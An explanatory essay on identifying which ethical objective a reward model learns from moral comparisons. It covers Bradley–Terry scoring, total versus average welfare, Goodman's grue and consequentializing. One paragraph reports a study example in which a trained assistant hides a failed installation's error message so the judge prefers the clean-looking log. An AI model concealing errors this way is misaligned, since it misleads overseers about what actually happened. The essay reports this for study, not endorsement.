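# Identifying the objective a reward model learns from human moral judgements

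## What is a reward model, and what would it mean for it to have learned an objective?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an outcome or an answer. Developers train it on human judgements to give higher scores to the things people judged better. They then use the scores to train a second system, the policy, which acts or answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers developed it for goals that are hard to specify, since people can often say which of two answers is better even when nobody can write down what makes an answer good. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

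Some of the judgements used to train reward models are moral. A judge (a person whose moral judgements serve as training data) might say that one reply to a question about lying is better than another, or that a self-driving car should have braked for the cyclist. When a model predicts such judgements well, we can ask which ethical objective it has learned. An objective here is a rule that ranks outcomes or actions from better to worse, for example by total or average welfare. Good predictions do not show which objective the model has learned, because rules that agree on nearly all everyday cases can disagree on rare ones. People also use "the objective it learned" to mean several different things, which we need to separate before we can say how to identify the objective.

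### From judgements to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method for training a reward model. A judge sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The developers take a language model and attach a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. They score both answers with this network, then adjust it so that the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. They usually go through the data only once, because the model tends to overfit with further passes.

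The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each option $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. If we write $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number at all, this becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

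where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores predict an even split. A score difference of 1 gives $1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.731$, so the model predicts that judges will choose the higher-scoring option 73% of the time. A difference of 2 predicts 88%, and a difference of 3 predicts 95%.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores affect its predictions. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 4.5 means nothing on its own. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran the same set of very short answers through ten public reward models, and the average score was about −30 in one model and about 17 in another.

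For a single comparison, with $r_c$ the score of the chosen option and $r_r$ the score of the rejected one, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

If the chosen option scores 1 higher, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the rejected option scores 1 higher it is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons. If many judges see the same pair and a fraction $p$ choose the first option, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives $\sigma(r_1 - r_2) = p$, so the best-fitting score difference is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For $p = 0.73$ that is almost exactly 1.

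So a score difference reflects how lopsided the judges' choices were, not how much better they thought the winner was. The loss pushes two scores apart just as hard when everybody agrees that one option is slightly better as when everybody thinks the other option is a catastrophe. Developers sometimes collect the strength of a preference, for instance on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that they mostly reduce it to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Meta included preference strength in the loss for its Llama 2 models but dropped it for Llama 3, when the gains shrank.

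### What moral judgement data look like

The simplest kind of data is a verdict on an act. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a system called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. Delphi labels "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" OK, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. It gives its verdicts in words, so it is not quite a reward model, though Jiang and colleagues report that others later used it to steer reinforcement-learning agents in interactive stories. Verdicts like these classify acts as wrong or OK but don't show which of two wrong acts is worse.

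Ratings do better here because they put different kinds of action, such as a small theft and an ungrateful refusal, on one scale. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) asked people to rate how ethical 50 actions were, from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good). One action was "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". Each action's score was the average of 20 people's ratings. A simple learning agent then repeatedly chose from ten actions at a time, and its reward was the chosen action's score plus a little random noise. Averaging the ratings assumes that a 40 means the same thing to every rater.

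Developers mostly train on comparisons, which avoid that assumption. The two options can be answers. For example, when someone asks what to do about a colleague who pockets small change, the judge might pick a reply that suggests talking to the colleague first over one that suggests looking away. The options can also be outcomes or whole courses of events. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a design for self-driving cars in which annotators watch two driving sequences and pick the more ethically appropriate one. The model scores each step, adds up the scores for each sequence, and applies the logistic function above to the difference between the two sums. The best-known collection of comparisons between outcomes is the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, with 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories according to *AllotNet*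 (2026).

Researchers can turn labelled examples into comparisons. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), for example, builds pairs from ETHICS, a dataset of short moral scenarios with labels. A pair might contain a reasonable and an unreasonable excuse for the same situation, or a more pleasant and a less pleasant scenario, and a label marks which of the two should score higher.

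### What "the objective it learned" can refer to

The most literal candidate for the learned objective is the full table of scores, with one number for every input the model could receive. This table exists, and someone can write it out if the set of inputs is small enough. Christian and colleagues did so for the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token (a word or a fragment of one) in each model's vocabulary as an answer, about 256,000 for the models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. "LOVE" scored highest in one model and "freedom" in another from the same developer. A complete table leaves out nothing about how the model scores, but it is close to useless as a description because it gives no way to predict a score other than looking it up.

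People usually want a short rule that reproduces the scores, or at least their order. "It ranks outcomes by total welfare" is such a rule, and if true, it predicts scores for cases nobody has looked up yet. The rule has to be the simplest one that fits, since endlessly many contrived rules fit any finite part of the table equally well. Which rule is simplest can depend on the vocabulary used to state it. There may also be no such rule, because a neural network's scores may not compress into a sentence, and some of what affects them has no place in any ethical theory. For instance, Christian and colleagues found that most of the ten models gave higher scores to words that are more frequent in English.

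The learned objective can also mean what the policy ends up pursuing. Training raises the policy's scores on the answers it produces, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The policy may never come near the cases that the reward model scores strangely, or it may find and exploit them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant tries to install software and the installation fails. In one run, the error message appears in the log. In the other, the assistant redirects the message so that the judge never sees it, and the judge prefers that run because a clean log seems like a good sign. Lang and colleagues prove that if judges choose by the logistic rule, and there is a fixed relation between what happened and what the judge saw, the fitted scores measure how good a run looks to the judge. A policy that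 is optimal by those scores therefore maximises how good its runs look. In the example, the judge values working software, but the scores favour clean logs, so the policy hides errors.

From here on, "objective" means a rule for ranking cases. A reward model has learned an objective if its scores put cases in the same order as the rule does, including cases unlike those in the training data. A model can meet this condition to a greater or lesser degree. The evidence for it is the table of scores, and how a policy uses those scores is a separate question.

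### The judges' objective and the model's objective

Suppose outcome A has 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 10, and outcome B has 2,000 people, each with a welfare of 6. Total welfare ranks B first (12,000 against 10,000), while average welfare ranks A first. Suppose also that none of the training comparisons varied the number of people.

Neither the existing data nor more computation on the reward model can show which of these rules lies behind the judges' answers. That requires asking people about cases like A and B. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference at around a dollar or more in 2026, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. The answers may also need interpreting, since professional labellers told to follow a given set of preferences might fall back on their own values, which Lambert lists as an open question. An AI judge would do the work for less than a cent,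 but its answers would be evidence about the AI judge rather than about people. There may also be no single rule to find. *AllotNet* warns that one reward fitted to the judgements of many cultures could come out as a rule that none of them holds.

Finding out which rule the reward model follows is much cheaper. The tester writes descriptions of A and B, runs the model on both and subtracts A's score from B's. If B scores 0.4 higher, the model predicts that 60% of judges would choose B, and its ranking matches total welfare in this case. The tester can then change the numbers and repeat the test as often as they like. The vocabulary sweep by Christian and colleagues used about 256,000 scores for one question and one Gemma-based model. At a dollar each, the same number of human comparisons would cost $256,000.

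However, the model scores a description of an outcome, and the wording of the description can change the score. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best, the new ranking was far from the reverse of the old one, and non-committal answers such as "depends" scored well on both. A careful tester would therefore test several wordings of A and B before drawing strong conclusions.

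A reward model gets only some of its values from the human judges, so an answer about the model is not necessarily an answer about the judges. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models on different base models while keeping the source and quantity of preference data fixed, and differences in values between the base models carried over into the reward models. If two such reward models rank a pair of options in opposite ways, at most one of them can agree with the judges.

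Christian and colleagues report rougher evidence for the same conclusion. They compared their ten models' rankings with a human ranking from a public website, where some 12,500 users had made 1.8 million pairwise choices among things, people and concepts. On average, two models ordered a pair of items the same way about 78% of the time, while a model and the human ranking agreed about 65% of the time (these percentages are converted from the reported rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.29, ignoring ties). Some gap was to be expected, because the website's users are volunteers, probably unrepresentative, and not the people whose judgements trained the models.

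Suppose the tester has established that the model ranks B above A in every wording. This is a fault if the developers wanted the model to score by average welfare, but not if they wanted it to score by total welfare. If they never considered the question, the result describes how the model ranks A and B but doesn't show a fault. A query tests for intended values, the values that the people training the model want it to score by, only when the tester knows the intended answer.

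Benchmarks avoid this problem by supplying the right answers. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* can report an accuracy because ETHICS labels one member of each pair as the right one. Delphi's 92.8% on unseen examples, against 60.2% for GPT-3, likewise measures agreement with the crowd's judgements. Jiang and colleagues are explicit that their model is descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people judge, which may or may not be what is right. Few people will dispute the labels for bears and fake news. But there is no label for A and B that everyone would accept, so a tester has to either supply an intended answer and defend it or report only which rule the scores follow.

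## Why do different ethical objectives fit the same everyday judgements?

Everyday cases often hold constant the feature that would make two objectives disagree. For instance, total and average welfare can rank two outcomes differently only if the outcomes contain different numbers of people. Suppose every outcome in the training data contains 10 people, and one reward model scores each outcome by 0.1 times its total welfare while another scores it by average welfare. If two outcomes have average welfare of 5 and 4, their totals are 50 and 40, so both models score them 5 and 4. The score difference is 1 under either model, so both predict that 73% of judges will choose the better-off group.

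With 10 people, a tenth of total welfare is the average, so the two models give every outcome the same score, whatever each person's welfare. They therefore have the same training loss, and a million more comparisons between outcomes with 10 people would not separate them. Training adjusts the scale of the scores until the predicted percentages match the judges' choices, so a model that started from some other multiple of total welfare would move towards a factor of 0.1.

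Now compare 10 people at a welfare of 5 with 20 people at a welfare of 3. The totals are 50 and 60, so the first model gives scores of 5 and 6. The averages are 5 and 3. The predicted chances that a judge chooses the larger population are

$$\sigma(6-5) = 0.73 \quad \text{(total)}, \qquad \sigma(3-5) = 0.12 \quad \text{(average)}.$$

Many other rules fit the groups of ten equally well. One subtracts a fixed amount $c$ from each person's welfare before adding up, so that an extra life improves an outcome only if its welfare is above $c$. With 10 people in every outcome, this lowers every score by $c$ and doesn't change the differences between scores. For the new pair, however, the predicted chance of choosing the larger population becomes $\sigma(1-c)$, which is 50% for $c = 1$ and 27% for $c = 2$. A suitable $c$ can give any percentage strictly between 0 and 100.

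A few comparisons with varying populations would separate the rules, but their effect on overall loss and accuracy might be hard to notice. Suppose one training comparison in a thousand looks like the new pair, and the judges choose by total welfare. On those comparisons, the average-welfare model has an expected loss of 1.59, against 0.58 for the total-welfare model. Averaged over the whole dataset, the models differ by 0.001 in loss and about 0.05 percentage points in accuracy.

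### Scott Alexander's argument

Scott Alexander thinks people learn their moral concepts from data with the same kind of gap. His Slate Star Codex post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) starts from the observation that even when two measures are strongly correlated, whoever comes top on one rarely comes top on the other. For example, the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip. Happiness seems to work like this too. Scandinavian countries lead when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, while Latin American countries lead when surveys ask how much positive emotion people feel.

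Alexander imagines a child learning the word "happy" from clear examples. Her father says that a millionaire with a loving family must be very happy, and her mother says that a prisoner in chronic pain must be very sad. These examples don't settle whether happiness is satisfaction with life or positive emotion. But if someone later asks her who is happier, a Finn who is satisfied but feels little positive emotion or a Costa Rican who is dissatisfied but feels a lot of it, she will have an opinion, and another child taught with the same examples may have the opposite one. The two could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness (an illustrative figure) and never find out that they mean different things by the word.

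Alexander then makes the same claim about morality. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict moral rules all agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. He argues that they agree because their systems were "trained on the same set" of familiar cases, and fitting those cases is much of what makes a system sound plausible. In other cases the systems diverge, which he compares to lines on the San Francisco Bay Area's rail map. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. In one of his examples, utilitarianism works fine as long as creating and destroying people is hard. Once it becomes easy, the theory splits into a version that favours ever more people and a version that opposes creating them, and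 he finds both awful.

The part about the child is right, given the examples she gets. As described, the millionaire is better off than the prisoner in every respect, so any positive weights on satisfaction and emotion give the correct answer. A verdict carries information about the weights when one option is better on one component and worse on the other. The exact percentage of judges who choose each option can also carry information, and formal results on identifiability apply there. One reader objected in the comments that the prisoner might be happier, for instance because he has found religion and accepts his punishment. That is possible, but it only makes the example less clear and doesn't help the child find the weights.

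The statistics of correlated measures explain less than the title suggests. Another commenter pointed out that the half of the essay about morality doesn't involve correlation, and instead concerns the familiar danger of predicting outside the training data. This seems correct. In the worked example, the two rules disagree about 20 people at a welfare of 3 because the number of people never varied in training. The case isn't extreme, and the rules would also disagree at 11 people. Alexander himself doubts the metaphor, since a person with a great grip still has fairly strong arms, whereas the best possible world by one moral system can be an abomination by another.

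His explanation of why moral systems agree also has a rival. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that three leading moral traditions, in their strongest forms, give the same answers about how to act, a claim that *Underdetermination in Normative Ethics* examines at length. If Parfit is right, some of the agreement might extend to unfamiliar cases, because it would come from the theories themselves and not only from the cases people used to select them. It is hard to settle which explanation is right for people's moral theories. But developers do fit reward models to a particular set of judgements, so the argument about reward models depends only on several objectives agreeing on that set, whatever the reason.

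### Disagreement in the middle of the range

Alexander's picture also assumes that different objectives agree in the familiar region. The blogger Alexey Guzey disputes this for happiness in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*. He argues that the most meaningful lives consist of constant struggle for an important goal, so people give up positive emotion for meaning at every level, "not just the tails". He quotes the head of a start-up who finds the pressure almost unbearable but the work more exciting than anything else, and a veteran who both loved and hated the Vietnam War.

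A handful of quotations can't establish a negative correlation, and Guzey doesn't really think they do. He draws further diagrams in which meaning and positive emotion rise together or show no relation, and concludes that since nobody can survey all the ways to live, people will pick the points that suit their story. This is a fair criticism of the essay's graphs. But if he is right about the trade-off, the child would see many lives that are high in meaning and low in pleasure, and hearing adults compare them would teach her how much weight each component gets. Conflict between components in ordinary life also makes an objective easier for a reward model to identify, provided that the training comparisons include it.

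Everyday morality offers many such conflicts. A commenter on Alexander's essay said she would choose a society with more personal freedom even if a traditional one left most people more content. Another described a politician who can get money for education only by agreeing not to fund abortion. The two sides of the abortion debate may both condemn killing people and still disagree about which beings are people. Even the difference between total and average welfare comes up in everyday decisions. *The train to crazy town*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the journalist Stephen Bush, who noticed that arguments for the great value of future people seem to make it wrong for him and his partner to remain childless. Couples often make that choice, but it is rarely presented as a moral comparison with a right answer.

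Which cases are familiar also changes over time. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Alexander's essay suggested that the title should refer to "Earth since 1800", because technology keeps turning remote questions into practical ones, and gave factory farming as an example.

The claim that moral systems agree on ordinary cases is true almost by definition if "ordinary" means a case on which the candidate objectives agree, and often false if it means a case from daily life. The claim does hold for many moral datasets, which consist largely of examples like killing a bear to please a child, where nearly every objective leads to the same verdict. A model can do very well on these datasets without settling the questions on which objectives differ.

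### Cases that separate objectives

Total and average welfare can rank outcomes differently when population size changes, and both give verdicts that most people dislike. Total welfare implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any group of very happy people, some much larger group whose lives are barely worth living is better. For example, ten people at a welfare of 5 have a total of 50, so 1,000 people at 0.1, with a total of 100, rank above them. Average welfare avoids this, but it can favour adding miserable people. If 10 people have a welfare of −10, adding 10 more at −8 raises the average to −9. *The train to crazy town* also discusses the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that the larger population can be better even if it includes lives of torture, as long as enough barely good lives make up for them. Total welfare implies this too, but objectives on which no number of slight benefits can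 compensate for extreme suffering do not.

Objectives that count results and objectives that restrict what the agent may do lead to different judgements about harming one person to benefit many. In the transplant problem, a surgeon can kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five who would otherwise die of disease. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* replaces the disease with a threat from the mafia, who will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Although the two cases look alike, they distinguish between different rules.

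| Objective | Transplant | Mafia threat |
|---|---|---|
| As few deaths as possible | Kill the one | Kill the one |
| As few killings as possible, by anyone | Do not kill | Kill the one |
| No killing by the agent | Do not kill | Do not kill |

An ordinary murder adds a death, adds a killing and makes the agent a killer, so it is condemned equally by a rule to minimise deaths, a rule to minimise killings and a rule never to kill. The transplant case, in which killing one person for their organs would save several others, separates the first rule from the other two. A tester who used only that case might wrongly conclude that the model respects a prohibition on killing, when it had instead learned to minimise the number of killings.

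Objectives that give almost identical scores at ordinary scale can disagree when quantities are extreme. Suppose one objective scores welfare as $U$ and another scores it as $1000(1 - e^{-U/1000})$, which levels off at 1,000. A welfare of 10 scores 10 under the first and 9.95 under the second, a difference that no realistic set of human judgements would reveal. If an option has a welfare of 10,000 but violates rights or breaks promises badly enough that both objectives subtract 2,000, the first gives it 8,000 points, while the second gives it about −1,000 and ranks it below doing nothing.

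In 1996 the economist Tyler Cowen considered what happens when welfare keeps being added to an option that is worse in every other way. He argued that under any theory that gives welfare some weight and can compare every pair of options, either the added welfare eventually outweighs everything else, or each extra unit matters less and less, so that no amount is enough. *The train to crazy town* sets out this argument and favours a third possibility, which is to accept that some options are not comparable. A reward model can't do this, because it gives every option a number and therefore ranks every pair.

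Ethical rules can also differ over extreme gambles. The philosopher Thomas Hurka imagines a button with a 51% chance of doubling all the welfare in existence and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Each press multiplies expected welfare by 1.02, so a rule that maximises expected total welfare requires pressing it again and again. After ten presses, expected welfare is 22% higher, but the chance that anything still exists is 0.12%. Under a rule with diminishing returns or an aversion to risk, even the first press may be wrong. Everyday gambles have small enough stakes that these rules mostly lead to the same judgements.

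Everyday examples can't show which property earns someone moral consideration, because most of the people in them are conscious, intelligent, alive and human all at once. Rules based on different properties can give different answers about beings that have only some of them. One commenter on Alexander's essay listed early fetuses, comatose people and sufficiently intelligent AI as such beings, and animals belong on the list too. Another commenter replied that there may be several questions here, since whether it is acceptable to kill a being and whether its welfare counts as much as a typical person's could depend on different properties. A tester who learns that a model gives weight to the suffering of pigs therefore still doesn't know whether it would penalise killing them painlessly.

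### Goodman's riddle

All of these are instances of a general problem about learning from examples, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Every emerald examined so far is green. We can pick a future date and define "grue" to mean green if someone examines an object before that date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is then also grue, so the hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue fit the evidence equally well. But they make conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning by induction therefore requires distinguishing predicates we can project to new cases from predicates we can't.

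An objective could rank outcomes by average welfare if they contain at most 10 people, and by the welfare of the worst-off person if they contain more. It would fit judgements about groups of ten exactly as well as an objective that always uses average welfare.

Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial to us because our language needs a date to define it. He introduced a second word, "bleen", which means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen afterwards, and would find our word the artificial one. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, discusses several proposed ways to exclude "grue", including banning predicates that refer to times and places and appealing to natural properties. Goodman himself proposed that "green" is better entrenched, meaning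 that people have successfully used it in many more past predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this doesn't solve the problem either.

But even a complete solution would only partly identify a moral objective. It would rule out the contrived objective that changes at 11 people, but it would not settle the choice between total and average welfare, because both are short, use familiar concepts, and have serious defenders. Something other than the data has to lead a learner, whether a child or a neural network, to apply one of them to new cases.

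### Theories that agree on every case

Total and average welfare disagree about some cases, but some moral theories may agree about every case even though philosophers treat them as opposites. According to consequentialism, an act is right because no available alternative has a better outcome. According to many other theories, some acts, such as breaking a promise, are wrong in themselves. To consequentialise one of these theories is to rank outcomes so that the rule "bring about the highest-ranked outcome" gives the same verdicts as the theory. Douglas Portmore's paper *Consequentializing moral theories* does this by taking whatever counts as relevant to an act's rightness in the theory and treating it as relevant to how good the outcome is. The outcome includes the act itself, so a broken promise can count against it.

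Counting broken promises can conflict with everyday judgements. Suppose that Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Breaking it would mean one broken promise instead of two, yet most people would say that he still shouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual solution, which is to let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is acting. For example, an outcome could score −10 for every promise that the agent breaks and −1 for every promise that someone else breaks. Abe then gets −2 if he keeps his promise and −10 if he breaks it, so he should keep it. If Bert were deciding, the −10 would apply to his promise instead.

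A reward model can't express Abe's rule if its input includes only the number of broken promises, because the rule depends on whose choice is being evaluated. The input must identify who is acting, or the model must score acts instead of outcomes. Otherwise the data format rules out a family of objectives before training begins.

Another method, which is completely general, is to rank the outcome of every act that a theory permits above the outcome of every alternative that it forbids. The ranking then reproduces the theory's verdicts by construction. Portmore and James Dreier both claim that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist equivalent, and *Going Algorithmic*, a chapter by Marius Baumann, quotes both versions of the claim. But if a theory holds that A is better than B, B better than C and C better than A, no set of scores can match it, since each score would have to be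 higher than itself. Campbell Brown also objects that some theories contain dilemmas in which every option is wrong, whereas a normal ranking of a few options always has something at the top. Dreier replies that such theories are implausible, and *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* describes at least five ways to accommodate them. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* claims that the method fails even for standard Aristotelian and Kantian ethics.

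However this argument is settled, reward models fitted to comparisons have the same limits as rankings. They can't represent judgements that form a cycle, or the judgement that every option is wrong, because no score marks where "permissible" begins.

Where the method does work, its success doesn't favour consequentialism, because other theories can be adjusted in the same way to match consequentialist judgements. A Kantian who says that right acts show proper respect for humanity can add that an act shows proper respect exactly when it maximises welfare, and will then agree with the utilitarian about which acts are right. *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* reports an argument that overlooks this, which claims that consequentialists can account for rights and duties while their opponents can't account for consequences.

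Philosophers disagree about whether two moral theories that rank every case the same way still differ. Dreier thinks they are the same view in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Baumann, in *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, compares them to rival scientific theories that fit all the same data but offer incompatible explanations. Someone testing a reward model doesn't have to take sides. If an objective is a rule for ranking cases, then two theories with the same ranking are one objective, and no hard case could separate them. A reward model's scores may therefore not show whether it is "a consequentialist", though they do show whether it scores killing one person above letting the mafia kill five.

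Different explanations for the same verdicts can still matter, because a change in belief or training can make the verdicts differ. A utilitarian who thinks that right acts are the ones God wills, and that God wills the greatest happiness, gives the same verdicts as a secular utilitarian until he changes his mind about what God wants. Similarly, two reward models could compute identical scores in different ways, and further training on new judgements might then make their scores differ.

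## How much of an objective can comparisons determine, even with unlimited data?

If an unlimited number of judges answered every comparison in a dataset, we would know the exact percentage who choose each option. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that percentage gives the difference between the two options' scores. Unlimited data would therefore give us only these score differences, and how much they determine the objective depends on how many objectives fit them. The dependence is easiest to see when the score is a weighted sum.

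### Solving for the weights

Suppose that a reward model scores each outcome by

$$r = w_T \times \text{total welfare} + w_A \times \text{average welfare},$$

and that training has to find the two weights. When every outcome contains 10 people, the total is always 10 times the average, so the score is $(10w_T + w_A)$ times the average. If 73% of judges choose a group with an average of 5 over a group with an average of 4, then

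$$10w_T + w_A = 1.$$

Every other comparison between groups of ten gives this same equation. Total welfare ($w_T = 0.1$, $w_A = 0$) and average welfare ($w_T = 0$, $w_A = 1$) both satisfy it. So does an odd rule with $w_T = 0.2$ and $w_A = -1$, which rewards a high total and penalises a high average.

A comparison across population sizes can supply the missing equation. Going from 10 people at a welfare of 5 to 20 people at a welfare of 3 raises the total by 10 and lowers the average by 2, so the score changes by $10w_T - 2w_A$. If 73% of judges choose the larger group, the change is 1 and the only solution is total welfare. If 12% choose it, the change is −2 and the only solution is average welfare. If exactly half choose it, the change is 0 and the solution is a mixture, with $w_T = 0.067$ and $w_A = 0.33$.

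Not every change in population size helps, though. Going from 10 people at 5 to 20 people at 0 lowers the total by 50 and the average by 5, which gives the old equation multiplied by −5.

In general, let $\phi(x)$ be the list of $k$ features of outcome $x$, and let the score be $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A comparison between $x_i$ and $y_i$, in which a fraction $p_i$ of judges choose $x_i$, gives one linear equation:

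$$w \cdot d_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad d_i = \phi(x_i) - \phi(y_i).$$

The data determine all the weights exactly when the differences $d_i$ span all $k$ dimensions, which takes at least $k$ comparisons. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual full-rank condition for a linear Bradley–Terry reward. When the condition fails, the data still determine the comparison for any new pair whose difference is a linear combination of differences in the data. For instance, data on groups of ten determine the comparison with 20 people at a welfare of 0.

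The condition assumes that the list of features is already known. Suppose that half of the judges choose 20 people at 3 over 10 people at 5. The mixture above explains this, but so does total welfare with 1 subtracted for each person, which makes the number of people a third feature. A choice between 10 people at 5 and 40 people at 2 can separate these explanations, because the mixture predicts that 73% of judges will choose the larger group, while the rule that subtracts 1 per person predicts 50%. A fourth feature, such as the welfare of the worst-off person, would require another comparison.

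A neural network has no fixed list of features, so at the extreme it could score every option independently. Comparisons would then determine only differences between scores. If judges compare A with B and B with C, we know the difference between A and C, but we know nothing about the difference between A and D unless some chain of comparisons connects them.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a small example in which the chain is missing. An engine has low or high mileage, and its owner can keep it or replace it. Every comparison is between keeping and replacing the engine at the same mileage.

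| Mileage | Action | True reward | Score recovered from preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The recovered scores give exactly the right difference between keeping and replacing the engine at each mileage (1.5 and 0.7). But keeping a low-mileage engine scores slightly worse than keeping a high-mileage one, even though its true reward is higher.

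Reward models for language have the same gap, because judges normally compare two answers to the same prompt. The data leave one free constant for each prompt, so if the model's scores for answers to different prompts are in a sensible order, that comes from how the network generalises. If a model gives "I stole a bicycle" a lower score than "I lied to my sister" as answers to different prompts, a tester who concludes that the model rates stealing as worse may be relying on a difference that no judge influenced.

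### When the ambiguity is harmless

A free constant for each prompt does no harm if the policy only has to choose between answers to the same prompt. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general framework. Let $f(R)$ be the unlimited data that judges would produce if their true reward function were $R$. Reward functions that lead to the same data form a group, and no learning algorithm can use those data to separate the members of a group. Now let $g(R)$ be whatever the developers want to compute from the reward function, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless for this purpose if

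$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

In the welfare example, total and average welfare belong to the same group if the data cover only outcomes with ten people. This is harmless if the policy divides treatments among ten patients whose number can't change, but not if it advises a government on measures that affect the birth rate.

Combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than using either alone if each separates some reward functions that the other can't. However, Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment, and they suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

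### Courses of events

The theorems that follow concern an agent that moves through an environment step by step. Each step consists of a state $s$, an action $a$ and a next state $s'$, and has a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The value of a course of events is the sum of its rewards, with each reward counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose that judges compare fragments of any length and choose by the logistic rule, with a known parameter $\beta$ for how consistently they pick the better fragment. Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues implies that unlimited comparisons then reveal the reward of every possible step exactly. The proof compares a single step with a fragment of no steps at all, whose value is 0. If a fraction $P$ of judges prefer the step to nothing happening, then

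$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The comparisons leave only the rewards of impossible steps undetermined, because the judges never see those steps. Skalse and colleagues call a change to such rewards a mask. For example, in a simulated environment where nobody can be born, creating a person is an impossible step, so its reward can be any number.

If judges see only complete courses of events from the beginning, more remains open. Theorem 3.9 implies that the data then allow masks of every step that the agent can't reach from a starting state, and also a change called potential shaping:

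$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, and that number is 0 for states where the story ends. Over a complete course of events, the contributions of all states after the first cancel, so the total changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. If $\Phi$ has the same value $k$ at every starting state, every total falls by $k$ and no comparison changes.

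For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose someone can make a promise and then keep it or break it. One reward function gives 0 for making the promise, 10 for keeping it and −10 for breaking it. Setting $\Phi$ to 10 in the state where the promise is outstanding and to 0 elsewhere gives a second reward function.

| | Make the promise | Then keep it | Then break it | Total if kept | Total if broken |
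|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | −10 | 9 | −9 |
| Shaped | 9 | 0 | −20 | 9 | −9 |

The shaped function gives a lot of credit for making a promise and none for keeping it. But both functions give the same total for any given complete story, including 0 for someone who never promises anything. They are therefore the same objective if we only want to rank complete stories, but not if we also want to say whether keeping a promise is good in itself. To tell them apart, judges would have to compare fragments of stories.

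### Order and strength of preference

So far, the judges have sometimes chosen the worse option, at a rate that depends on how close the options are. Judges who never erred would reveal less, because their answers would show which option is better but not by how much. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one with an even chance of a good result or a bad result worth −10. If the good result is worth 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and is the right choice. If the good result is worth 9, the average is −0.5 and the safe action is right. But a judge who compares the three results without error ranks them in the same order in both cases, so even unlimited answers don't show which action to take.

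Under the logistic rule, the percentages would differ. With $\beta = 0.1$, 75% of judges prefer the good result to the safe one if the good result is worth 11, and 71% if it is worth 9. With $\beta = 1$, the difference is still there in principle, but only about 1 judge in 60,000 chooses the safe result if the good one is worth 11, and 1 in 8,000 if it is worth 9.

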